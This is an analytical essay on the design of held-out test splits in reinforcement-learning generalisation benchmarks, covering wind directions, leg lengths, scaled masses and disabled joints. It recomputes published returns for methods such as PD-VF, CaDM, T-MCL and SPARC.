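For the continuous split, Raileanu and colleagues divide a circle into 20 directions, 18° apart. They train on directions 1 to 15 and test on directions 16 to 20. The five test directions lie in the 108° gap between directions 15 and 1. Direction 18, in the middle of the gap, is 54° from the nearest training direction on either side.

Testing on held-out wind directions is interpolation when measured by angle, because a circle has no ends and any held-out direction lies between two training directions. But Raileanu and colleagues describe the test as extrapolation because the held-out directions form an unbroken stretch of the circle.

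They are right if the context is the force rather than the angle. Suppose the wind pushes with strength $F$. The training winds nearest to direction 18 are 54° away, so they push in that direction with a force of only

$$F\cos 54^\circ = 0.59F$$

The wind in direction 18 pushes with the full force $F$, which is 1.7 times the most that any weighted average of the training winds can push in that direction. It therefore lies outside the convex hull of the training forces. In Ant-wind, where $F$ is 4.0, the most a weighted average can reach is 2.35.

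Being outside the hull is not enough to make a test difficult. Because a circle curves outwards, every point on it lies outside the hull of the others. If training left out only direction 18, its neighbours would supply 95% of the force in that direction, and the test would be very mild. The distance from the hull is therefore more informative:

| Held-out direction | Angle to the nearest training direction | Distance from the hull, as a share of $F$ |
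|---|---|---|
| 16 and 20 | 18° | 22% |
| 17 and 19 | 36° | 36% |
| 18 | 54° | 41% |

The same split also holds out a combination of conditions that appear separately in training. In Spaceship, the "direction" is a pair of charges, $(\cos d, \sin d)$. Training includes ships that face two positive charges, two negative charges, or a negative first charge and a positive second one. It never includes a positive first charge with a negative second one, which four of the five tests use. Similarly, training includes tailwinds and winds from either side, but no tailwind that also pushes the robot towards one particular side.

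The best description depends on what the policy has to do. If it resists the wind by pushing back, wind direction 18 requires it to push harder in the opposite direction than any training wind did. If it picks a gait according to the wind's angle, a gait halfway between two it learned in training may be enough.

PD-VF's encoder is well suited to angles, at least in Swimmer, where $z_d$ is a two-number vector of length 1 and every possible code is therefore a point on a circle. The encoder can put a held-out current at the wrong point on this circle, but not outside it. In Ant-wind the code has eight numbers, so a held-out wind could get a code unlike any from training. Still, in t-SNE plots for all three continuous tasks, the held-out conditions lie on the same smooth curve as the training ones.

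In Ant-wind, the code also contains information about the policy that produced the transitions. Raileanu and colleagues explain that each specialist learns to apply an amount of force that suits its own wind and keeps applying it in other winds. The estimate of a new wind may therefore depend partly on which specialist controls the first two steps.

### Leg lengths that training never varied

Each of the Ant's legs has an upper segment and a lower one, which Raileanu and colleagues call the leg and the ankle. In the training versions of Ant-legs, all four upper segments have medium length, and each ankle is short, medium or long. This gives 3⁴ = 81 possible robots. The researchers treat ants with the same numbers of short, medium and long ankles as equivalent and keep one from each group.

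That rule produces 15 groups. In three of them all four ankles are equal, in six there are three of one length and one of another, in three there are two pairs, and in three there is one pair plus one ankle of each remaining length. The standard formula for choosing four items from three kinds gives the same result:

$$\binom{4+3-1}{4} = 15$$

This grouping puts some bodies together even though no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. For example, an ant with two short and two long ankles can have the short ones next to each other or diagonally opposite. Treating only rotated and mirrored bodies as equal gives 21 groups rather than 15. Even these 21 groups combine some robots that differ for this task, because an ant that must walk in a fixed direction will probably move differently with short front legs than with short left legs.

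The published environment counts are inconsistent. The appendix reports 75 training policies for each task, which fits 15 conditions with five policies each. It also lists 15 training and 5 test conditions for Ant-wind, but then gives its total as 16, with 4 for testing. The second pair of numbers probably belongs to Ant-legs. *Towards More General and Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Raileanu, 2021), a thesis that repeats the study, numbers the training ants from 0 and the four test ants from 12 to 15 in its plots, which leaves 12 for training. Removing the three ants with four equal ankles would reduce 15 to 12, but neither document mentions doing this.

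In the four test ants, the upper segments and the ankles are each either short or long. All four legs of an ant are presumably alike, so the four ants cover every combination of upper segment length and ankle length. The upper segments are a new feature in the test, and the pattern of ankle lengths is also new unless training included ants with four short or four long ankles.

Either way, the test changes a factor that training kept constant. Short and long upper segments never occurred in training, so this is not a test of held-out combinations. It is also less discrete than it looks, because the upper segment could have any length between short and long. Training covered only one upper-segment length, so every other length is extrapolation. The paper gives no figures for short, medium and long, so the extent of the extrapolation is unclear.

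Training may still help the dynamics encoder somewhat. A longer upper segment and a longer ankle both lengthen the leg, so the encoder might give an ant with long upper segments the same code as one with long ankles. But the joint between the segments is in a different place on the two ants, so the gait for long ankles may not suit the ant with long upper segments.

Two other splits would separate these difficulties. A designer could test new arrangements alone by keeping the upper segments at medium length and holding out some of the ankle patterns. To test a held-out combination, training could include short upper segments with long ankles and long upper segments with short ankles, and the test could use long upper segments with long ankles.

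### Swimmer: the best policy hardly depends on the current

In the cross-evaluation tables, P8 is the policy trained in direction 8, exactly opposite direction 18. In each of the five held-out directions, P8 has a higher return than the specialist trained in that direction.

| Held-out direction | Specialist's return | P8's return |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 117 | 124 |
| 17 | 134 | 153 |
| 18 | 168 | 180 |
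| 19 | 189 | 200 |
| 20 | 137 | 211 |

P8 also beats each of the other 14 training specialists in the direction that specialist was trained for. Using P8 in every direction would therefore do better in this test than always choosing the specialist trained for the current direction.

A simple calculation explains why. The Swimmer's reward is mostly its forward speed, summed over 1000 steps. Raileanu and colleagues give the current a strength of 0.1. If that is a speed in metres per second, a current from directly behind adds about 0.1 × 1000 = 100 points to the return, and a current from directly ahead subtracts 100. The return of a policy in direction $i$ should then be about

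$$b + 100\cos\left(18^\circ (i-1)\right)$$

where $b$ is what the policy would score in still water, and direction 1 is straight ahead. With $b = 39$, this formula matches P1's return to within 2 points in all 20 directions. With $b = 123$, it matches P8's to within 9 points.

The current therefore carries the robot along but has little effect on which way of swimming is best. Four of the 20 policies (P1, P3, P4 and P20) have a $b$ of only about 40, while the other 16 have values between about 95 and 125. P20 is the specialist for a held-out direction, and its low $b$ is why it scores 74 points less than P8 there. P1 and P2 trained in neighbouring currents but have very different values of $b$, so the differences probably come from luck in training rather than from the currents.

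The formula also predicts a generalisation gap of −68 for P8, even though P8 has not adapted to anything. The held-out directions include many helpful currents, so P8 averages 174 in them but only 106 in the training directions.

A good score in this test shows that a policy swims well, not that it can recognise an unseen current. The PPOall baseline, a single PPO policy trained in all 15 training conditions without information about the current, did worse than PD-VF in the tests. P8 shows that a policy can do well here without that information, so something in PPOall's training must have made it do worse.

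### Ant-wind: the choice of policy matters

The wind has a much larger effect on which Ant policy is best. In direction 18, the 20 policies' returns range from 30 for P8 to 679 for the specialist for that direction, so choosing a policy at random would often give a low return.

Yet one of the training policies, P5, reaches 602 in direction 18, or 89% of the specialist's return. In the other four held-out directions, the best training policy beats the specialist:

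| Held-out direction | Lowest of all 20 policies | Specialist | Best training policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 600 | 654 (P15) |
| 17 | 77 | 515 | 687 (P15) |
| 18 | 30 | 679 | 602 (P5) |
| 19 | 249 | 489 | 813 (P5) |
| 20 | 196 | 392 | 639 (P6) |

The specialists in this table are not an upper bound, although Raileanu and colleagues use them as one. The specialist for direction 20 has less than half the return of P16, which reaches 804 despite being trained in a different held-out direction. Each row of the published tables describes a single policy, so one unlucky training run can lower a specialist's score considerably. For the comparison with PD-VF, the researchers averaged the specialists over five runs, which makes the reference steadier but still not a true maximum.

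The angle between two winds also predicts the best policy poorly. P5 was trained 126° from direction 18, yet it does better there than P15 (546) and P1 (473), the two policies trained closest to that direction. A method that picks the specialist for the nearest known wind would not choose P5 there, but it would still work reasonably well, with an average return of about 590 over the five directions.

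The tables also show that holding out a different arc would have made the test harder. Directions 9 to 13 are mostly headwinds, and many policies that are good elsewhere fail there. P5 gets a return of 947 in direction 3 but −264 in direction 11, where P12 gets 235. If training had left out directions 9 to 13, the best remaining policy in direction 11, the middle of that arc, would have been P14, with a return of 45, or 19% of P12's. In the middle of the arc that Raileanu and colleagues held out, which has the same width and geometry, the corresponding figure is 89%, from P5. The published test therefore covers one of the easier parts of the circle, and a method could pass it without being able to handle an unseen headwind.

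### How much room each test leaves for adaptation

Comparing two ways of using the training policies measures how much a method could gain by adapting. The simpler way is to use the policy with the highest average return in the training directions for every test, which requires no adaptation and no knowledge of the test results. The other is to use the best training policy for each held-out direction, which requires the full table. The figures below are averages over the five held-out directions.

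| Task | Specialists | Fixed policy chosen on training results | Best training policy for each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 149 | 174 (P8) | 174 |
| Ant-wind | 535 | 551 (P5) | 679 |
| Spaceship | 0.68 | 0.85 (P2) | 0.92 |

In all three tasks, the fixed policy does at least as well on average as the specialists. Choosing a policy separately for each direction adds nothing in Swimmer, 0.08 in Spaceship (where the maximum return is 1), and 23% in Ant-wind. Adaptation therefore helps substantially only in Ant-wind. The fixed policy's result in Ant-wind also depends on a close choice between P5 and P6. P6 was nearly as good as P5 in the training directions (363 against 374), but it averages only 458 in the held-out ones.

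The low average for Spaceship's specialists comes mostly from one failure. The specialist for direction 16 scored 0.00 everywhere, including in its own direction, and so did P1 and P4. Without direction 16, the specialists average 0.85.

Raileanu and colleagues conclude from their tables that no policy trained in one condition generalises well to the others. This is a fair description of Ant-wind as a whole, where P5's returns range from 962 down to −264, but it is wrong for Swimmer. Swimmer returns also vary greatly between directions, but most of this variation comes from the current and would remain under any policy.

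### PD-VF's results on the four tasks

Besides PPOall, Raileanu and colleagues compared PD-VF with three other methods. PPOdyn is a single PPO policy that also receives the code $z_d$ as input, so it has the same information about the dynamics as PD-VF. RL² is the recurrent method that had trouble with the 2018 robots. MAML trains a policy's starting weights so that a small update adapts them to a new condition, and here it could make one update based on the same few transitions.

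PD-VF outperformed these methods in most test conditions, and it came close to the specialists in Swimmer and Spaceship. But a well-chosen fixed policy also matches the specialists in these two tasks, so coming close to them is weak evidence of adaptation. The comparison with PPOdyn is more useful, because it suggests that a learned choice among many policies can work better than a single policy that takes the same code as input.

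In Ant-wind, PD-VF also did better overall than a version that used the specialist from the training condition with the most similar code. But in the plots, its average return stays below 600 in every held-out direction, though in each one some training policy scores above 600. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PD-VF, because its figures average five runs, while the best training policies come from single runs chosen with hindsight. Still, the recordings probably contained suitable behaviour that PD-VF either didn't choose or didn't reproduce accurately.

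The gap to the specialists was largest in Ant-legs. Four averages printed on the plot appear to be the specialists' returns on the test ants: 695, 862, 374 and 758. The plot's scale ends below 500, which suggests that PD-VF reached at most 58% of the specialist's return on the second ant and 66% on the fourth. The first specialist's average is an unreliable reference because its returns had a standard deviation of 291 over five runs, compared with 18 for the second.

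These results don't show that discrete variants are harder than continuous ranges, because the two tests also differ in what varied during training. Ant-legs changes a factor that training held constant, while Ant-wind tests new directions of a wind that varied throughout training. A fairer comparison would vary the length of the upper leg segments during training and hold out some lengths, or test the Ant-wind policies with a change absent from their training, such as a heavier torso.

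Raileanu and colleagues published no cross-evaluation table for Ant-legs, so the cause of the shortfall is unclear. If a specialist for one of the training ants walks well on the test ants, PD-VF failed to choose it and needs a better encoder or value function. If none does, the recordings contained no suitable gait, and PD-VF needs more varied training robots.

### Later work with the same winds and robot

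*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) reused Ant-wind with 16 training and 4 test directions, although its appendix also mentions 17 for training. The paper describes the test directions as a quarter of the circle, but 4 out of 20 is a fifth. If the directions are evenly spaced, every test direction is within 36° of a training direction, compared with 54° in the original split.

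Bobrin and colleagues build on the forward-backward representation (FB), which learns how often each policy in a family would visit each state, using recordings without rewards. FB can then compute a policy for a newly specified reward without further training. Plain FB averages over all the winds in its recordings, so its policies may not suit any of them. Belief-FB adds an encoder that infers the wind from a trajectory of random exploration in the test condition. Rotation-FB extends Belief-FB and also keeps the policy codes for different winds apart. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five runs.

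| Method | Information about the wind | Training directions | Held-out directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | none | 390 ± 40 | 250 ± 30 |
| HILP | none | 410 ± 45 | 410 ± 40 |
| Oracle-ID | number of the environment | 780 ± 30 | 50 ± 20 |
| Belief-FB | inferred code | 680 ± 60 | 550 ± 50 |
| Rotation-FB | inferred code | 740 ± 40 | 640 ± 40 |

Oracle-ID had the highest return in training and the lowest in the test. It receives the environment's number as a one-hot vector. The entry for a new wind was always 0 in training, so the policy never learned how to respond to a 1 there. This encoding discards the fact that direction 16 is next to direction 15 and makes all winds equally unrelated, like a set of disabled joints. In effect, the encoding alone turns a continuous split into a discrete one.

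Bobrin and colleagues found that the inferred codes lie almost perfectly on a circle, with the held-out winds in the right places, so neighbouring winds have neighbouring codes. Rotation-FB lost 14% of its return on the held-out directions and Belief-FB lost 19%. HILP, an earlier method that learns distances between states, lost nothing, but its return was 230 points below Rotation-FB's.

A second experiment shows the same pattern on a range with endpoints. In a simulated scene with objects to manipulate, training covered friction from 0.4 to 1.0 and the test covered 0.1 to 0.3. Oracle-ID's score fell from 0.95 to 0.0, while Rotation-FB's fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

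For wind, Rotation-FB's result of 640 isn't directly comparable with PD-VF's results, because Rotation-FB is given a whole exploratory trajectory before it starts, while PD-VF is given only two transitions. The two methods also train on different data.

Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues object in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) that PD-VF can't improve in the test condition because its weights stay fixed. They train PPO on a normal Ant, let it continue learning after a hardware fault, and report that it outperforms PD-VF's published Ant-legs results on comparable tasks. They also argue that PPOall was a weak baseline, since training on very different conditions at once can make a policy worse at each of them.

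Their second argument fits the Swimmer tables, where a policy trained in a single current did well. The first comparison, however, is between continued training and a zero-shot test. PD-VF gets four transitions on each new ant, whereas Schoepp and colleagues estimate that robots as complex as the Ant need days of experience to recover nearly normal performance. Continued learning may well be the better option for a robot that can practise safely after a fault, but a robot that must walk immediately can't use it.

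## Scaled masses and disabled joints in one family of benchmarks

Ant-wind and Ant-legs are hard to compare because they change unrelated properties of the robot. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) built two tests that seem better matched. One scales HalfCheetah's masses and joint damping, and the other disables one of its joints. Each has a training set and two test sets, labelled moderate and extreme. Later studies kept these labels but applied them to different robots.

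### Predicting forwards and backwards

The context-aware dynamics model (CaDM) predicts how the robot will move, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. Its context encoder receives the last 5 or 10 transitions, each as an action and the change of state that followed, and turns them into a code $z$ of ten numbers. Two networks then use this code. The forward network $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the backward network $b$ works out the current state from the next state and the action. Training minimises

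$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\left[\log f(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,z)+\beta\,\log b(s_i\mid s_{i+1},a_i,z)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the backward task and $M$ is 5 or 10. The code comes from transitions before time $t$ but has to help with the $M$ steps after it, so it needs to capture lasting properties such as mass.

Suppose a HalfCheetah gains less speed than usual from a given torque. A code that means "heavy" lets the forward network predict a small gain at the next step, and lets the backward network infer that the robot was already moving almost as fast one step earlier. Lee and colleagues added the backward task to keep the encoder from focusing too narrowly on the forward motion of the training robots. On extreme HalfCheetahs, the full method did better than versions that predicted only forwards.

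The planner uses only the forward network. It works much like the planner in the original disabled-joint tests, but it samples 200 sequences of 30 actions and then samples again around the best ones. The test is zero-shot, although the planner is given the reward formula.

Lee and colleagues combined the encoder with two kinds of forward model, a plain single network and a probabilistic ensemble of five networks that each predict a range of possible next states. They also gave the code to PPO policies as an extra input.

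### The moderate and extreme HalfCheetahs

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws two factors from the same list, one for the mass of every body part and one for the damping of every joint.

| Set | Possible values of each factor | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| training | 0.75, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15, 1.25 | 25 |
| moderate | 0.40, 0.50, 1.50, 1.60 | 16 |
| extreme | 0.20, 0.30, 1.70, 1.80 | 16 |

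Every test robot has both an unfamiliar mass and unfamiliar damping, as in the corner design of 2018, so no test covers a heavy HalfCheetah with familiar damping. Measured in ratios, the test sets also extend much further towards light robots than heavy ones. The lightest extreme robot has 27% of the mass of the lightest training robot, while the heaviest is 44% heavier than the heaviest training robot.

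The "moderate" and "extreme" labels are less reliable for Ant, where Lee and colleagues multiply the mass of two legs by a factor and divide the mass of the other two by it. The training factors run from 0.85 to 1.0. The moderate factors are 0.20 to 0.40 and the extreme ones 0.40 to 0.60, so the "extreme" ants are closer to the training ants. Yet all 12 methods scored lower on extreme than on moderate, which suggests the two lists are swapped in the parameter table.

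### What the crippled version holds out

Lee and colleagues state that one randomly chosen actuator fails in CrippledHalfCheetah, but their table of parameters has no row for this robot. Something else probably varies too, because a dead motor can't be moderately or extremely dead. Yu, Dunion and colleagues (2024), in *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, list the missing values in an appendix:

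| Set | Disabled joint | Mass and damping factors |
|---|---|---|
| training | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0.75, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15, 1.25 |
| moderate | 4 or 5 | 0.40, 0.50, 1.50, 1.60 |
| extreme | 4 or 5 | 0.20, 0.40, 1.60, 1.80 |

Joints 0 to 2 belong to the back leg and joints 3 to 5 to the front leg. On this account, training covers failures of every back-leg joint and the front thigh, and the tests disable the front shin or foot. The tests therefore hold out the joint, mass and damping together, whereas the original disabled-joint tests changed only the joint.

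This second-hand list is not fully reliable. It gives the ordinary HalfCheetah the same extreme values of 0.20, 0.40, 1.60 and 1.80, which contradicts the 2020 table. It also attributes the settings partly to *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a different split, in which the crippled HalfCheetah always has "leg 0" disabled in training and "leg 1" in the test. The exact joints held out in 2020 are therefore uncertain, but both later descriptions combine a new failure with new masses and damping.

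Changing everything together leaves two of the four possible conditions empty:

| | Familiar mass and damping | Unfamiliar mass and damping |
|---|---|---|
| familiar disabled joint | training | not tested |
| unfamiliar disabled joint | not tested | moderate and extreme |

A lower score in the crippled test could come from the disabled joint, from the mass and damping, or from their combination. Results on the ordinary HalfCheetah don't separate these causes, because all its joints work.

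If the list is right about the joints, the moderate and extreme tests disable the same two and differ only in mass and damping. With the ensemble and encoder, the crippled robot's return fell by 676 points from training to moderate and by another 1,325 from moderate to extreme. About two-thirds of the total loss therefore occurred between two tests with the same disabled joints. This seemingly discrete test would then mostly measure a continuous change, although unfamiliar masses may do more harm when the joint failure is also unfamiliar.

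### How much of the training return survives

Dividing a method's test return by its training return gives the share of performance it keeps. This works reasonably well for HalfCheetah because the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for torque, so a robot that stands still scores about zero. It would be meaningless for Pendulum, where all returns are negative. The table shows shares calculated from Lee and colleagues' mean returns over five runs.

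| Method | HalfCheetah: training return | moderate | extreme | Crippled: training return | moderate | extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain model | 1561 | 66% | 44% | 1005 | 87% | 57% |
| plain model with encoder | 3537 | 44% | 36% | 2435 | 56% | 40% |
| ensemble | 4347 | 46% | 33% | 1847 | 104% | 66% |
| ensemble with encoder | 8264 | 86% | 56% | 3295 | 79% | 39% |
| PPO | 2043 | 40% | 28% | 2060 | 59% | 38% |
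| PPO with encoder | 2652 | 46% | 39% | 2357 | 62% | 43% |

The crippled test looks harder with the ensemble and encoder, but easier with the plain model and encoder and with most other methods. One method never learned to run. Of the other 11, 9 kept a larger share of their performance on the crippled robot in both the moderate and the extreme test.

The reversal occurred because the encoder helped the ensemble less on the crippled robot than on the ordinary HalfCheetah. On the ordinary HalfCheetah, adding the encoder multiplied the ensemble's return by 1.9 in training, 3.5 in the moderate setting and 3.3 in the extreme setting. On the crippled robot, the factors were 1.8, 1.4 and 1.05, so the benefit almost disappeared in the extreme setting. The encoder multiplied the plain model's return by similar factors on both robots.

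Lee and colleagues don't explain this difference. Perhaps mass and damping varied in training, so the encoder learned to recognise them and could extend this to new values. If joints 4 and 5 always worked in training, however, all five networks learned that commands to those joints move the robot. They would then all make the same wrong prediction, and combining them would not help.

The shares are also imprecise. If the training and test averages are treated as independent, the gap between 56% and 39% for the ensemble with encoder is about two standard errors. Its gap in the moderate setting, and both gaps for the plain model with encoder, are about one standard error or less. Lee and colleagues chose each model by its highest return during training, which kept the test results out of the choice but probably inflated the training returns slightly, making the shares slightly too low.

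A policy can keep a high share of its training return and still be a poor controller. On moderate HalfCheetahs, the model without an encoder kept 66% of its training return and the model with one kept 44%, but the model without an encoder scored only 1027, against 1556 for the other. The encoder lowered the share because it improved the training return even more than the test return. The ensemble without an encoder did slightly better on the moderate crippled robots than on the crippled training robots, though it did much worse on the extreme ones. Losing a joint in the front leg may be less of a handicap than losing one in the back leg.

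Dividing the crippled robot's share by the ordinary robot's does not reliably isolate the effect of the joint. The calculation assumes that the effects of mass, damping and joint failure multiply independently, and that a robot with a dead joint responds to extra weight as an intact one does. Neither assumption has to hold. On moderate, the result is 93% for the ensemble with encoder, as if the new failure had reduced the return by 7%, but 128% for the plain model with encoder, as if it had increased the return.

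Another problem with the labels is that a model can score higher on extreme factors than on moderate ones, as two did on SlimHumanoid, a simplified two-legged humanoid. Its training factors run from 0.80 to 1.25, its moderate factors are 0.60, 0.70, 1.50 and 1.60, and its extreme factors are 0.40, 0.50, 1.70 and 1.80. The plain model with the encoder scored 1758 in training, 1229 on moderate and 1488 on extreme. The plain model without the encoder scored 1004 on moderate and 1156 on extreme.

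This is probably not successful extrapolation. The gain from moderate to extreme with the encoder is about one standard error. The reward includes 5 points for every step in which the torso is at a normal height, so a humanoid that stood still for the full 1000 steps would collect almost 5000. None of the planners came close to that even in training, so they had not learned to control this robot. PPO with the encoder had learned to control it, and its return fell as expected, from 10,455 in training to 4976 in the moderate setting and 3015 in the extreme one.

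### Separate tests for mass and damaged legs

*Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) again separated the two kinds of change and dropped the moderate and extreme labels. Its HalfCheetah varies only in mass, which is scaled by 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 in training and by 0.1, 0.15, 2.75 or 3.0 in testing. Training never includes the standard robot, but includes two masses that count as moderate tests in the context-aware benchmark. A crippled Ant replaces the crippled HalfCheetah, with one of three legs damaged in training and the fourth in testing. Mass and damping stay fixed, so this test is purely discrete, although the fourth leg mirrors one damaged in training.

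T-MCL gives the forward model three output heads. For each stretch of recorded motion, training updates only the head that predicts it best, so the heads specialise in different robots. During a test, the planner uses whichever head has been most accurate over the last ten transitions. The method also keeps CaDM's encoder.

On HalfCheetah, one head received all the recordings at mass 0.25 and 74% of the recordings at 0.5. A second head received 96% of the recordings at 1.5, and the third received 87% at 2.5. T-MCL thus divides a continuous range of masses into a few groups and assigns a new mass to the nearest group. A method that works with discrete categories can therefore solve a continuous split.

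T-MCL averaged 19,280 on the unseen HalfCheetahs, compared with 2,224 for the probabilistic ensemble. On the crippled Ant, its score was 3.5 times CaDM's. The HalfCheetah result isn't comparable to the 7,087 that CaDM's ensemble reached on moderate robots, because half of the new test masses are very low. A HalfCheetah with a mass factor of 0.1 and normal motors has ten times the usual strength for its weight and may run much faster.

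The training set also affected which methods did well. CaDM didn't consistently improve on the ensemble alone in Seo and colleagues' experiments, although it had more than tripled the ensemble's return on moderate HalfCheetahs in the earlier study. Seo and colleagues attribute the inconsistent improvement to having few training environments, which makes a context code difficult to learn. They trained on four HalfCheetah masses, while the earlier study used 25 combinations of mass and damping.

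### The same masses on HalfCheetah and Ant

Mu and colleagues combined the two kinds of change again in 2022. For both HalfCheetah and Ant, they used the training and moderate values from HalfCheetah, with no extreme set. In their crippled Ant, leg 0, 1 or 2 is disabled during training and leg 3 during testing. Their encoder, DOMINO, produces several separate codes, ideally one for each factor that varies, and a PPO policy takes them as input.

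| Robot | Training | Test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2472 | 1034 | 42% |
| crippled HalfCheetah | 2503 | 1326 | 53% |
| Ant | 227 | 216 | 95% |
| crippled Ant | 233 | 132 | 57% |

The crippled test looks easier than the ordinary one on HalfCheetah but much harder on Ant, even with the same method and the same mass and damping values. PPO with T-MCL's encoder shows the same pattern. Which test is harder therefore depends on the robot as well as the method. However, the Ant policies performed poorly even in training, and when a robot barely moves, changing its mass can't reduce its return much.

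### New robots under the old labels in 2024

Yu and colleagues extended the benchmark to ten robots and brought back the moderate and extreme labels. Their method trains an encoder by comparing episodes from the same robot. The encoder learns to give high-return episodes similar codes, far from those of low-return episodes, so that the code reflects which behaviour works. They added this to two existing methods, TESAC and CCM, and called the results SaTESAC and SaCCM. All four use SAC as the learning algorithm.

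For the ordinary HalfCheetah, the training and moderate values stayed the same, but the extreme factors became 0.20, 0.40, 1.60, 1.80 and 4.00. Two of these are also in the moderate set, so 4 of the 25 extreme combinations are also moderate ones. The overlap is more serious for Ant, whose training, moderate and extreme sets all contain 0.40 and 1.60. A quarter of its moderate combinations are identical to training robots, so the moderate split isn't strictly held out.

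The failures in the crippled robots follow a different rule for each body:

| Robot | Training | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| crippled HalfCheetah | one front-leg joint | one back-leg joint | any two joints |
| crippled Ant | no leg or any one leg | any one leg | two legs |
| crippled Walker | one right-leg joint | one right-leg joint | one left-leg joint |

All of these tests use mass and damping values outside the training range. The moderate tests for Ant and Walker hold out nothing else, since every joint failure in them also occurs in training. HalfCheetah's moderate test also disables a joint that is not disabled in training, so the label "moderate" covers both purely continuous tests and one that mixes continuous and discrete changes. HalfCheetah's extreme test changes the number of failures as well, and Walker's extreme test uses mirror images of the training failures.

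The table gives mean returns over five runs for the two HalfCheetahs.

| Method | HalfCheetah: training | moderate | extreme | Crippled: training | moderate | extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESAC | 6298 | 3173 | 1159 | 3967 | 874 | 846 |
| SaTESAC | 7430 | 4058 | 1780 | 4328 | 1143 | 1540 |
| CCM | 6955 | 3963 | 1325 | 3481 | 821 | 873 |
| SaCCM | 7154 | 3849 | 1926 | 4478 | 1007 | 1027 |

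On the ordinary HalfCheetah, the four methods kept 50% to 57% of their training return in the moderate test and 18% to 27% in the extreme test. On the crippled HalfCheetah, they kept only 22% to 26% in the moderate test. The crippled version now looks much harder, although it was easier for most methods in 2020. The new choice of joints may well be the reason, because these policies were trained only with front-leg failures and then tested with a damaged back leg.

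Three of the four methods scored about the same with two disabled joints and extreme masses as with one disabled joint and moderate masses. SaTESAC scored higher in the extreme setting, but its standard deviations were 664 and 1094, so the difference is well within the noise. The new encoder training significantly improved both methods on HalfCheetahs with extreme masses and no disabled joints. When joints were also disabled, the gains were not significant, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.11.

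SaTESAC kept 90% of its return on moderate crippled ants and 81% on extreme ones, but on the crippled Walker it kept 81% and 41%. Both moderate tests use familiar failures, which probably helps explain why the shares are much higher than on the crippled HalfCheetah.

Returns from 2020 and 2024 are not directly comparable because the episodes differ in length. Yu and colleagues run crippled HalfCheetah for 2000 steps and list 1000 for the earlier version. SaTESAC's training return of 4328 is therefore about 2.2 points per step, lower than the 3.3 per step from the CaDM ensemble's return of 3295.

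The appendix that lists the old settings also compares the new methods with published CaDM results. It describes the conditions as identical, but they differ for Ant. The CaDM figures come from ants with unequal leg masses, and the new ones come from ants whose whole body changes in mass and damping. SaTESAC's training return on Ant is 908 in this comparison but 7314 on the study's own Ant. For HalfCheetah, the appendix repeats the extreme scores from the main experiment, although the two lists of extreme values differ. CaDM's ensemble scored 4662 on extreme HalfCheetahs, far above SaCCM's 1926, but the comparison is unfair if SaCCM's test included robots with four times the normal mass.

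Yu and colleagues defined "moderate" and "extreme" differently in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In training, they varied either the cube's mass or the table's friction and kept the other at its lowest value. The moderate test used held-out combinations, with both raised within their training ranges. The extreme test added values outside those ranges. SaCCM succeeded in 93% of training episodes, 57% of moderate ones and 36% of extreme ones.

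*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), which is about zero-shot generalisation to new physics, still cites the 2020 model, CaDM, but it is unclear whether anyone still uses CaDM's moderate and extreme sets. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* varies mass and damping on HalfCheetah and Ant, as the older benchmarks did, but also varies friction and torque, giving up to 36 varying parameters per robot instead of two.

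## Unseen winds in MuJoCo and unseen cars in a racing simulator

The benchmarks with scaled masses and disabled joints rely on a few variants that researchers built by hand. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) instead used the roughly 500 cars already in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo 7 and held out about 100 of them. They also tested the paper's method, SPARC, on MuJoCo robots in unfamiliar winds.

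### Learning to infer the context from recent motion

SPARC simplifies rapid motor adaptation (RMA), the encoder-based method with which the robot fell in most of the tests with damaged legs. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the method in two phases on a simulated four-legged robot. In the first phase, the policy has access to the true context, which is 17 numbers describing properties such as friction and payload. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

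A real robot has no access to those 17 numbers, so in the second phase another network learns to produce the same code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second of motion. The policy and the first encoder stay fixed. During this training, the robot acts on the new network's estimates, even when they are wrong. If the robot always had the true code, the data would show only smooth walking, and the network would not learn to recognise the context from clumsy motion.

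SPARC needs only one phase. It maintains an expert policy, which receives the true context, and an adapter policy, which receives the last 50 observations and actions. Each training step has four parts:

1. The adapter policy chooses an action, and a memory buffer stores the result along with the true context.
2. QR-SAC, a variant of SAC that predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average, improves the expert policy on a batch of stored steps.
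3. The adapter policy's history network $\phi$ moves closer to the expert's context encoder $\psi$ by reducing $\lVert\phi(h)-\psi(c)\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the recent history and $c$ is the true context.
4. The adapter policy copies its other layers from the expert.

The test uses only the adapter policy, so it is zero-shot and doesn't require the true context. The history network's target shifts because the expert's encoder keeps changing, but the designer doesn't have to choose which saved version of the expert to freeze. Grooten and colleagues suspect that this choice is RMA's weak point.

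The researchers compared SPARC with RMA and three simpler policies. The first receives only the current observation. The second also receives the history, but never the context, even during training. The third, called the Oracle, receives the current observation and the true context, even during testing, but no history.

### Winds beyond the training range

For the MuJoCo robots, the context is a horizontal wind speed $x$ and a vertical wind speed $z$. The ranges come from the researchers' code page, *SPARC*.

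| Robot | Training $x$ | Training $z$ | Test $x$ | Test $z$ |
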